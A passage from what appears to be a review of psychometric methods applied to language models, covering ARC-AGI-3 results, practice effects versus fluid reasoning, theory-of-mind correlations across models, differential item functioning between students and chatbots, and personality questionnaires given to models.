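A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. A model that completes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for it, and later levels count for more. If a model did this on the first of five levels in every game and completed no others, its total would be only 1.7%, because the first level has a weight of 1/15. The best score in March 2026, 0.5%, is therefore compatible with some success on first levels.

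By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its score still depended heavily on the test setup, as did the scores of two later models reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
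| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The gap between the two columns therefore probably reflects how much a model can retain more than how well it can reason about a new game. The highest score Faisal reports on the standard setup is 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

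### Better reasoning or practice on a type of puzzle

A rise from 3% to 95.8% could mean that models have become better at fluid reasoning, that they have had more practice with grid puzzles, or both. Practice also raises people's scores. John Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 50 studies in 2007 and found that people who retook an ability test gained about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, and more if they were coached or took the identical test.

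Practice can also produce a large gain that doesn't transfer. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson and colleagues, a student practised repeating digits for about 230 hours and increased his span from 7 digits to 79. When the researchers switched to letters, his span was about 6. He had learned to group digits into running times and other familiar numbers, which didn't help with letters.

Researchers could use the factor equation to separate gains in ability from gains due to practice. Suppose three fluid reasoning tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If fluid reasoning improves by one standard deviation, scores on the tests should rise by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. Practice on the first test raises only that test's intercept. So if scores rise by 2.4 on the first test and by 0.7 and 0.6 on the others, better reasoning accounts for 0.8 of the first test's gain and practice for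 the remaining 1.6.

Jelte Wicherts and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2004 to study the Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence test scores over the twentieth century. In five sets of data, they found that the tests did not work the same way across generations, so improvements in the underlying abilities couldn't explain the whole rise. Models' scores on ARC-AGI have risen far faster, which gives at least as much reason to doubt that improved ability explains all of their gains.

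There is some direct evidence that models have practised on similar puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning even though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. The foundation believes that developers' models have trained on so many similar puzzles, intentionally or not, that they need much less reasoning to solve new ones. Gemini 3's use of the code shows that it knew the format, but doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

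Systems much smaller or simpler than today's language models can also do fairly well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch that solved 44% of the puzzles in the first version and 7% in the second. Faisal mentions another network, with 76 million parameters, that scored 35.69% on the second version. A program with no neural network, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33%. These systems infer rules they haven't seen before, so they aren't just recalling answers. Case and Danger's method also isn't limited to grids, since a version of their program rediscovers equations from data. But Vakde's network learned only from the puzzles, which suggests that a moderate score doesn't require a broad reasoning ability.

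Models that had improved rapidly on the grid puzzles scored below 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared. This fits the view that their gains came from practice on the puzzles and did not transfer. However, the games also require exploration and memory over many moves, so a model could have improved at fluid reasoning and still failed.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 since then is harder to attribute to practice alone, because the games used for scoring are private and their designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones. GPT-6 Astra also improved on very different tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and better results at operating a computer. A gain in fluid reasoning would explain all of these improvements, but so would separate training for each kind of task. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus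 (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but said that nobody yet knows how robustly it can model new environments.

A controlled experiment would be more convincing than comparing released models. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, include grid puzzles in the training of only one, and test both on abstract proofs and analogies with invented alphabets. If the puzzles improved fluid reasoning, the copy trained on them should also do better on the proofs and analogies.

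Wu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on thousands of puzzles that involved moving a shape, copying one, or both. The models improved at the operations they had practised but still struggled with puzzles that combined the two. Their practice didn't transfer even to a slightly different grid puzzle. The result may not hold for current models, because these two were small and did not reason at length before answering.

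## Theory of mind and the abilities it goes with in people

Working memory, fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge clearly correlate in people, so researchers know which correlations to look for in language models. Theory of mind, or working out what others think and want, is harder to check. Dowker, Frye and Tsuji (2023), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities*, note that psychologists still disagree about whether it is a single ability.

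### The human pattern

The standard test for children is the false-belief task. Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a box. The child has to say where Anna will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, but most three-year-olds choose the box.

Children with better language do better on false-belief tasks. In 2007, Karen Milligan and colleagues combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the two, or 0.31 after controlling for age. In 2014, Rory Devine and Claire Hughes combined 102 studies of children aged three to six and found a correlation of 0.38 between false-belief performance and executive function, or 0.22 after controlling for age and verbal ability.

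Children also tend to pass theory-of-mind tasks in the same order. In a 2004 study, Henry Wellman and David Liu tested 75 children aged three to five. Of these children, 95% understood that another person can want something different from what they want, 59% passed a false-belief task, and 32% understood that people can hide what they feel. Sixty of the children fitted the expected order of five tasks exactly.

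Adult tests should arguably correlate too. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* explains that we use beliefs, desires, perceptions and emotions together to make sense of behaviour. For example, we understand that a man looks for his keys in a drawer because he wants them and saw them there earlier, and that he will be surprised if they are gone.

Theory-of-mind tests for adults often barely correlate with each other. In the Strange Stories test, people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, they choose a word for the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, a 2019 review by Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, reports an average correlation between the two of 0.089 across 27 samples. Even if each test had a reliability of just 0.5, correcting for measurement error would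 raise this only to 0.18. In a 2019 study, Katherine Rice Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay gave children and adults varied theory-of-mind tasks and found little coherence among the tasks at any age.

Some correlations are higher, but they may not be specific to theory of mind. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, scores on the Eyes test correlated at 0.42 with scores on stories about mental states, but also at 0.35 with scores on control stories about physical events.

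Theory-of-mind tests are therefore only loosely related in people, so a language model that does well on one and badly on another still fits the human pattern. Low correlations between these tests across models would be closer to the adult pattern than high ones. A researcher would need about 990 unrelated models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.089. The link between theory of mind and executive function is easier to test, because detecting a correlation of 0.38 requires only about 50 models. But the 0.38 comes from young children, who still differ greatly in basic skills, so the link might be weaker among models that all write fluently.

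### An early comparison with people

The best-known comparison of language models with people is *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on understanding false beliefs, irony, hints and faux pas, and on the Strange Stories test, and compared them with a total of 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except faux pas, which was the only one where the largest Llama 2 model did better than people.

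GPT-4's low score on the faux pas test came from caution, and Llama 2's high score came from a bias. In a typical story, a guest insults some curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. The models had to say whether the speaker, here the guest, knew. GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't give enough information, but it did very well when the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't. Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker didn't know, even in stories that suggested the speaker did.

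These models are now several generations old, and three kinds of model are too few to show which abilities go together.

### Correlations across many models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models 13 tests from psychology. Two of the tests measured social reasoning. One was the false-belief task, with Strachan's items, and the other was recursive mindreading, which has questions such as what Anna thinks Ben wants, with up to seven levels of nesting. The remaining 11 tests covered working memory, cognitive control, memory for past events, and metacognition (judging one's own accuracy).

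If these five groups correspond to abilities in models, a model's score on one test should help predict its score on another in the same group, beyond what its general performance predicts. Hou and colleagues predicted the scores of each model family from patterns in the other families. Adding the tests from the same group reduced the prediction error by 3%, with a 95% interval from −6% to 6%. About 15% of random groupings did at least as well. This result pools all five groups, so it doesn't rule out a link between the two social tests.

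The same data provide weak evidence about executive function. Hou and colleagues compared six correlations between tests in models with the same correlations in people, including how false belief correlates with the Stroop task and with operation span. Five of the six were higher in models, but only one difference was reliable, and it didn't involve false belief.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied the link between theory of mind and pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 open models, average accuracy on 22 theory-of-mind datasets correlated at 0.68 with average accuracy on 16 pragmatics datasets.

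This is less impressive than it looks, because averages correlate more highly than the single tests that make them up. If every pair of datasets correlates at $r$, and all have equal variance, averages over $k_1$ and $k_2$ datasets will correlate at:

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k_1k_2}}{\sqrt{(1+(k_1-1)\,r)(1+(k_2-1)\,r)}}$$

The general reasoning tasks that Kearns analysed had an average correlation of 0.64. If all the theory of mind and pragmatics datasets correlated with each other at that level, the average scores for the two sets would correlate at 0.97. A correlation of 0.68 between the averages requires a correlation of only about 0.10 between each pair of datasets. Either most of these datasets have little in common, or the datasets within each set are closely related but theory of mind and pragmatics are partly separate.

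Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that, with model size and type held constant, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics better than general language scores did. The language scores came from two benchmarks, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another, while the theory-of-mind scores were averaged over 22 datasets. The larger average is probably a better measure of general capability, which could explain the advantage without theory of mind.

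Their experiments inside 20 of the models are more informative. They found the units (individual values in a network's layers) that differed most between stories about mental states and control stories, then set the most different ones to zero, up to 1% of all units. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than when they zeroed an equal number of units that had shown little difference. This suggests that the two abilities share components. However, accuracy did not fall reliably more on pragmatics than on the language benchmarks. It fell about as much on entity tracking, the ability to follow the state of objects through a series of changes, as on theory of mind. The shared components may therefore keep track of what is happening in a story, whether or not it involves anyone's beliefs.

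The best evidence for a separate social ability comes from games. *SocialGym* (2026) tested ten models in games that included Chameleon and Spyfall, in which some players share a secret and others try to discover it. Measures of the models' social behaviour during play correlated at 0.85 (Chameleon) and 0.91 (Spyfall) with FANToM, which tests whether a model can track what characters know after they miss part of a conversation. The same measures correlated at only 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning.

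General capability, as those two benchmarks measure it, can't easily explain this. Suppose that the Chameleon measure correlates at 0.51 with MMLU-Pro. Whatever the correlation between MMLU-Pro and FANToM, controlling for MMLU-Pro can't reduce the 0.85 below:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85^2-0.51^2}{1-0.51^2}} \approx 0.79$$

With only ten models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval is roughly 0.47 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.85, and −0.18 to 0.86 for one of 0.51. The separation also depends on the measure. Models' overall ratings in the hidden-role games correlated at 0.75 to 0.90 with tests of both general reasoning and theory of mind, so winning seems to require both.

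Other results show less agreement between social tasks. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) compared nine models on two tasks, one about taking another person's visual perspective and one about the intentions of animated triangles. The rank correlation was −0.19, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.76 to 0.54. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* argues that predicting a partner's behaviour and adapting to it are separate skills in models, neither of which implies the other. For example, a model might correctly predict that its opponent will always play rock and still fail to play paper.

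### Order of difficulty and changes in wording

The order in which children come to pass theory-of-mind tasks may not match the order of difficulty for models. *CogToM* (2026) found that models did much worse on a "yummy–yucky" task than on other tasks about desires, although desires are among the first mental states that children understand. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, people's accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points with each level of recursive mindreading, while models' fell by only 0.4. Like children, earlier models did worse on beliefs about beliefs than on simple false beliefs, according to work cited in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Models could still show human-like correlations even if their order of difficulty differed.

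Small changes to a story can also make a model fail. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly inferred that someone who hadn't looked inside would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which many such errors disappeared once the story stated the physical implications, such as that the person could see the popcorn. The altered task therefore tests whether a model knows that people can see into transparent bags, as well as theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) similarly warns that deliberately tricky items may measure general reasoning instead.

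Extra physical reasoning may not explain every inconsistency. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o matched people on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Newer models may be more consistent, since *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links training in step-by-step reasoning to better performance on altered tasks.

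In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 versions of 12 stories, varying the wording systematically. Only 14 of the models reliably took account of whether a character had seen an object move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. A tenfold increase in model size added about 8 points.

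One change in wording affected people and models in much the same way. Both were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the", although John's knowledge was the same. A model's sensitivity to wording therefore does not always show that it lacks a human ability.

Hou and colleagues tested 54 models on 14 main false-belief items. Depending on how they presented the items, between 16 and 34 of the models got all 14 right. This changes the range of scores and so probably distorts the test's correlations with other abilities.

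### A study that would fill the gap

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) suggested giving people and models a battery of theory-of-mind tasks and checking whether the tasks correlate in each group. Trott (2026) uses the term "differential construct validity" for the possibility that one task measures different things in people and models. Trott, Pamela Rivière and Cameron Jones address the question directly in a 2026 workshop paper, *Do different theory of mind tasks for LLMs measure the same thing?* But the larger studies described above mostly report averages over many tasks or several groups of tasks. They don't compare the full table of correlations between individual theory-of-mind tasks in models with the one in people.

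A minimal study would need about 50 unrelated models to detect a correlation of 0.38 between theory of mind and executive function. It would need about 160 to detect a correlation of 0.22, which is what remains in children after controlling for age and verbal ability. The study would also give the same written tests to several hundred adults.

| Tests | Purpose |
|---|---|
| False belief, faux pas and visual perspective, with two tests of each | To see whether different theory-of-mind tasks correlate, and whether tests of the same kind correlate more |
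| Matched stories without mental states, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable | To separate theory of mind from following a story |
| Vocabulary, grammar and comprehension | To test the link with language |
| Card sorting and the Stroop task | To test the link with executive function |
| Mathematics and specialist knowledge | To estimate general capability |

Each ability would need to be tested in at least two answer formats. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept. If all the theory-of-mind tests were multiple choice and all the language tests required written answers, format alone could make theory of mind look like a separate ability from language.

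The items would also have to be new and fairly hard. *CogToM* found that current models got most questions from older theory-of-mind tests right 90 to 100% of the time, and people average 98% on the false-belief stories that Hou and colleagues used. Scores this high leave little variation to correlate among either models or people. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, conclude from 16 studies that the datasets models do best on are probably easier because of accidental patterns in the text. Researchers should therefore check whether models can answer the new questions when key parts of the story are missing.

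As with working memory and reasoning, researchers should compare the correlations before and after controlling for general capability. For example, if two theory-of-mind tests correlated at 0.55 across models and each correlated at 0.70 with general capability, their correlation after controlling for general capability would be only 0.12, so the tests would share little that is specifically social.

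## People and language models answering the same test items

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing correlations among models with published correlations among people, who usually took different tests. Giving both groups the same questions removes that difference and lets researchers check whether each question relates to the rest of the test in the same way for people and for models.

### How item response theory describes a question

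Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, with 0 as the average, and $b$ is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones, and $c$ is the probability that someone of very low ability gets it right by guessing. On a four-option question with $a$ = 1, $b$ = 0 and $c$ = 0.25, a test-taker of average ability has a 63% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 1 has an 80% chance.

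Discrimination plays much the same role as a factor loading, and difficulty much the same role as an intercept. Suppose this question had a difficulty of 0 for people but 1 for models. A model of average ability would then have a 45% chance of answering correctly, compared with 63% for a person of the same ability. This difference is called differential item functioning. If the discrimination also differed, the question would measure the ability better in one group than in the other.

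### Testing a question for differential item functioning

Researchers start by matching people and models on ability, usually by their scores on all the other questions in the test. They then compare how often matched people and models get the question right, and flag it if the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. In this invented example, 200 people and 100 models answer the same question:

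| Score on the other questions | People who got it right | Models that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 150 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| High | 40 of 50 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Overall, the models do slightly better, but only because more of them have high scores. Among test-takers with similar scores, the models' success rate is 20 percentage points lower. The usual measure of this gap is a ratio of odds. In the low group, people's odds of success are 60 to 90, or 0.67, and the models' are 4 to 16, or 0.25. In the high group, people's odds are 4 and the models' are 1.5. People's odds are 2.67 times the models' in both groups. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines such ratios across groups. A ratio of 2 or more, in either direction, is large by a standard rule from educational testing, so the question would be flagged as harder for models.

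A more flexible method uses logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 RG$$

$R$ is the score on the other questions, and $G$ is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the gap between people and models is $\beta_2$ at every level of ability; otherwise, the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

Both methods can find only relative differences. If every question were equally harder for models, they would look less able overall, and no question would stand out. Matching can also create apparent weaknesses. Suppose a test has 20 questions, and models do as well as the average person on ten of them and 20 points better on the other ten. A person with the same total score as a model must then be about 10 points better than the average person on every question. Compared with such people, the models will appear 10 points ahead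 on one half of the test and 10 points behind on the other, even though they do at least as well as the average person on every question.

### A chemistry test and a university entrance exam

Researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel applied both methods to people and chatbots (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*). They used answers from 931 high-school students on a 22-question chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people on the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They gave both tests to six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-5.2. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, which gave 120 sets of answers per test.

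Logistic regression flagged ten questions in each test. In chemistry, four favoured the chatbots and six favoured the students. Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged questions and described what eight of them required.

| Question | Students correct | Chatbot runs correct | What it required, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 86% | Avoiding the common mistake that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions |
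| 16 | 43% | 92% | Keeping track of concentration as a solution changes |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting diagrams of particles |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Interpreting diagrams of particles |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Careful reading and a calculation in several steps |
| 15 | 78% | 36% | Noticing what a phrase about gas volumes implies |

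The students also had higher raw scores on these questions, so matching alone doesn't explain their advantages. The experts' explanations are less certain, because the experts knew which group each question favoured before they examined it and didn't look at unflagged questions. If several unflagged questions also have diagrams, diagrams can't fully explain the chatbots' failures on questions 6 and 7.

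The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 46 of the 62 questions in the two tests, including all 20 that logistic regression flagged. For each of those 20, the published results of the two methods disagree about which group the question favours. For example, the Mantel–Haenszel results list question 6 as favouring the chatbots, although their success rate on it was 44 points lower than the students' and the two groups had similar averages on the whole test (76% and 71%). Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the conflict as a reason to distrust the Mantel–Haenszel method. A more likely explanation is that the labels for one method are the wrong way round, because noise would not reverse the direction for all 20 questions. If so, the two methods agree about these questions.

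Zeinfeld and colleagues also checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeating the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression flagged nothing in the entrance exam. In the chemistry test, it flagged three questions in more than 10% of the runs, including question 5, one of the original ten. Students' answers to these three questions were hardly related to their scores on the rest of the test, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding questions of this kind.

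This check does not address the main weakness of the sample, which is that the 120 runs come from only six chatbots and so are not 120 separate test-takers. If 70% of people can answer a question, the success rate among 120 randomly chosen people will typically differ from 70% by about 4 points. With six randomly chosen people, each person's answers copied 20 times, it will typically differ by about 19 points. Chatbots vary a little from run to run, so the figure for them is probably somewhere in between. A stricter check would have replaced the chatbots with six people, each copied 20 times. The 44-point gap on question 6 would probably remain even then, because nearly all students got that question right, but some smaller gaps might not.

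Near-perfect scores cause a different problem. The chatbots were right at least 98% of the time on seven of the 22 chemistry questions. On question 20 they were always right, while 55% of students answered correctly. This is the third-largest gap in the test, yet neither method flagged the question. One possible reason is that neither method works well when a group has no wrong answers, because its odds of success are then infinite.

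### Whether the same questions are hard for both

Across the 22 chemistry questions, the published success rates of students and chatbots correlate at about −0.07, so how hard a question was for students barely predicts how hard it was for the chatbots. With only 22 questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.48 to 0.36.

Even a perfectly ordinary student wouldn't match the class exactly, because one set of answers contains a lot of luck. If a student's chance of answering each question equals the class's success rate, the expected correlation between that student's answers and the success rates is:

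$$r = \frac{SD(p)}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate on each question and $\bar{p}$ is its average. In the chemistry test this gives 0.185/0.452, or 0.41. For the average of six such students, the value rises to about 0.74. The six chatbots are well below that, so luck can't easily explain why different questions were hard for them.

In a larger comparison of this kind, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, 2025) tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 1,053 four-option questions. Of these, 549 came from a national assessment of American schoolchildren (252 on reading, 204 on history and 93 on economics), and 504 were reading questions for people learning English.

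The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each option, averaged over four orderings of the options, rather than counting right and wrong answers. They then checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability on questions that more people got right. The larger models were far more certain than people, so the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to resemble the human answers as closely as possible. They made this adjustment on the same data they used for the comparison, so the results are a best case.

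Correlations were highest on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the 18 models. Most other correlations were weaker. In an analysis that used item response theory to predict how an average pupil would do, some models were more confident on the harder history questions for fourth-graders than on the easier ones. Neither bigger models nor any one family of models did consistently better.

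Correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 are about what a single student would get in the chemistry example. This comparison favors the models, though, because a probability is less affected by chance than a single answer. If the same questions were hard for a model as for people, its correlation should be higher than a single student's.

The models also mostly didn't share people's preferences for particular wrong answers. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a rule that gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models predicted people's choices better than this rule, and only on the intermediate reading questions. The models resembled one another much more closely than they resembled people.

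Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models' reading comprehension may resemble the human ability more than their recall of history or economics does. Another explanation they offer is that more of the history and economics questions included images, which the models received only as written descriptions. Some questions may also have been in the training data, because the American assessment publishes old questions online. A question will be easy for a model that has memorised the answer, however hard it is for pupils, which would weaken the correlation. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the newer chatbots in the Weizmann study may also have had test questions in their training data.

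Other studies have found much closer agreement. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which question difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from people's answers. Agreement evidently varies a lot between tests and models, so a single figure can't describe how alike people and models are in general.

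Zhou and colleagues' own experiment used 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer as a typical pupil, the rank correlation between the problems' difficulty for the model and for the pupils was only 0.24. They then gave the model descriptions of imaginary pupils who had mastered some of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. The correlation rose to 0.86 with random combinations of skills, and to 0.90 with combinations in the same proportions as among the real pupils. The 0.90 was the best result from eight versions of the experiment with different models and settings.

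The model could therefore predict which problems a pupil with missing skills would get wrong, even though those problems weren't hard for the model. Such predictions are useful for designing tests, but they don't show how the model's own abilities are organised.

### The same models in different languages

Question difficulty can change a great deal even when the test-takers stay the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 questions from a translated version of MMLU in seven languages. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language, then put the estimates on a common scale using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank changed least between languages.

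On average, 48% of the arithmetic problems and 32% of the MMLU questions tested were significantly harder or easier in another language than in English, after allowing for how hard that language was overall. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest rate in arithmetic, at 63%. Across both tests, these differences in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by an average of about 22 percentage points.

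These percentages may be somewhat too high. The significance test treats the models as independent, but they came from a public leaderboard where many are closely related. A poor translation can also change a question's meaning. But the correlations between languages, which don't depend on the significance test, are also modest. The difficulty rankings of the arithmetic problems had an average correlation of 0.50 between pairs of languages. The correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian, for example, but only 0.19 for French and Telugu.

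The average of 0.50 is similar to the best correlations that Säuberli and colleagues found between people and models, though the two figures come from different methods and are only roughly comparable. Still, if the problems that are hard for the same models can differ this much between French and Telugu, a correlation of 0.5 between people and models is not strong evidence that the two have different abilities.

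### Factor structures of people and models

The most direct comparison would be a factor analysis of people's answers and models' answers, to see whether the same questions group together in both. Säuberli and colleagues' data don't allow this because they include only overall results for the people, not each person's answers. The Weizmann data from Zeinfeld and colleagues include individual answers from thousands of people, but they cover only six chatbots, too few for a factor analysis.

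Treating each run as a test-taker would produce a factor, but it would probably separate old chatbots from new ones, because their scores formed two clusters, one for each generation. Pooling generations can make two questions correlate even if one is about diagrams and the other about oxidation states.

Asking one model to play many characters doesn't solve the problem either, because the answers describe the characters rather than the model and tend to vary too little. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people with model-played characters on two rating scales of digital skills. The characters scored higher on average, and the standard deviation of their scores was only 62% of people's for computer skills and 73% for mobile devices.

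A sound comparison would need many unrelated models, individual answers from people, and new questions that are not too easy for either group. Researchers could then test whether the questions have the same loadings in both groups, as they do when testing for measurement invariance between groups of people.

### A different ability or a different route to the answer

If a question is harder for models than for equally able people, it may measure a different ability in models, or it may also require something else that models are bad at. Zeinfeld and colleagues give a human example of the second possibility. A mathematics question with difficult wording can be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. We wouldn't conclude that the second-language speakers have a different kind of mathematical ability, because the question also measures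 reading. Rewriting it in simpler language should close the gap.

The same kind of experiment would work with chatbots. If they answered questions 6 and 7 correctly when a written description replaced the diagram, their difficulty would be with reading diagrams, not with chemistry. If they still failed, and also failed other questions about the same concept, the gap would be better evidence of a difference in how they understand chemistry.

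Even then, the conclusion would depend on what chemistry ability includes. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) searched 42,180 questions from American school tests in English and mathematics for words linked to differential item functioning among pupils. Many of the words came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose, so the questions weren't necessarily faulty. Chemists have to read diagrams, and an examiner could reasonably count this as part of the subject. On that definition, the chatbots have a real weakness in chemistry, and a chatbot and a student with the same total score may be good at quite different parts of it.

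Even if people and models found the same items difficult, that wouldn't prove that the items measure the same ability in both. *Position* argues that a human construct may not apply to models even if the questions have similar statistical properties in both groups. For example, long sums might be harder for people because they forget intermediate results, and harder for models because each written step is another chance to make a mistake.

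A question's discrimination is better evidence than its difficulty of whether it measures the same ability in people and models. A question can be much harder for models and still measure the same ability, provided that the models that get it right also tend to do well on the rest of the test. For ten of the 20 questions that logistic regression flagged in the Weizmann study, the gap between people and chatbots changed with ability, which suggests that discrimination differed between the two groups. However, the study included six chatbots, so this result mostly reflects the difference between two chatbot generations.

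When Dhar and colleagues compared the same questions across languages, the questions' rankings by discrimination correlated at only about 0.10, much less than their rankings by difficulty did. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore hardly do so in Swahili, even when both versions measure nearly the same abilities. If a question's discrimination differs between people and models, researchers should check that the difference persists when they reword or translate the question before they attribute it to a different construct.

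## Personality and attitude questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have used personality questionnaires more than any ability test to check whether human factors reappear in language models. These questionnaires don't measure ability, but the results are relevant to it because they show how answers can look like evidence of a construct when they have another cause, such as a tendency to agree with statements.

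Most of these studies use the Big Five, psychologists' standard list of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). Good questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. An extravert should agree with "I am extraverted" and disagree with "I am introverted".

### Models answering for themselves

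*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and about a million people answered 50 personality test items. It measured how much people and models tended to agree with items regardless of content, on a scale where 4 means strongly agreeing with everything. People averaged about zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5.

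They then looked for the five factors in a 60-item questionnaire. The models' answers hardly varied from one attempt to the next, so each model also answered as 100 different characters. The items did not form the five expected groups for any of the three models. The comparative fit index was between 0.24 and 0.58. For people on a similar questionnaire it was 0.71, which is also a poor fit. Llama 2's answers still had an internal consistency of up to 0.94.

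*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared questionnaire answers from 365 people with those from about 400 completed questionnaires for each of three GPT models. One model's answers varied too little for factor analysis. The other two produced mostly arbitrary factors, the first of which consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Honesty correlated with psychopathy at −0.57 in people, −0.24 in GPT-4 and +0.41 in GPT-3.5.

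Neither study sampled many separate models, so these failures don't show how traits are related across models. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or more, so they were almost indistinguishable. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores.

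### Separating a trait from a response habit

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items to measure how much of the difference between models comes from response bias, a preference for one end of the scale whatever the item is about. If a test-taker has trait level $\theta$ and bias $b$, and the scale has midpoint $m$, the average answers should be:

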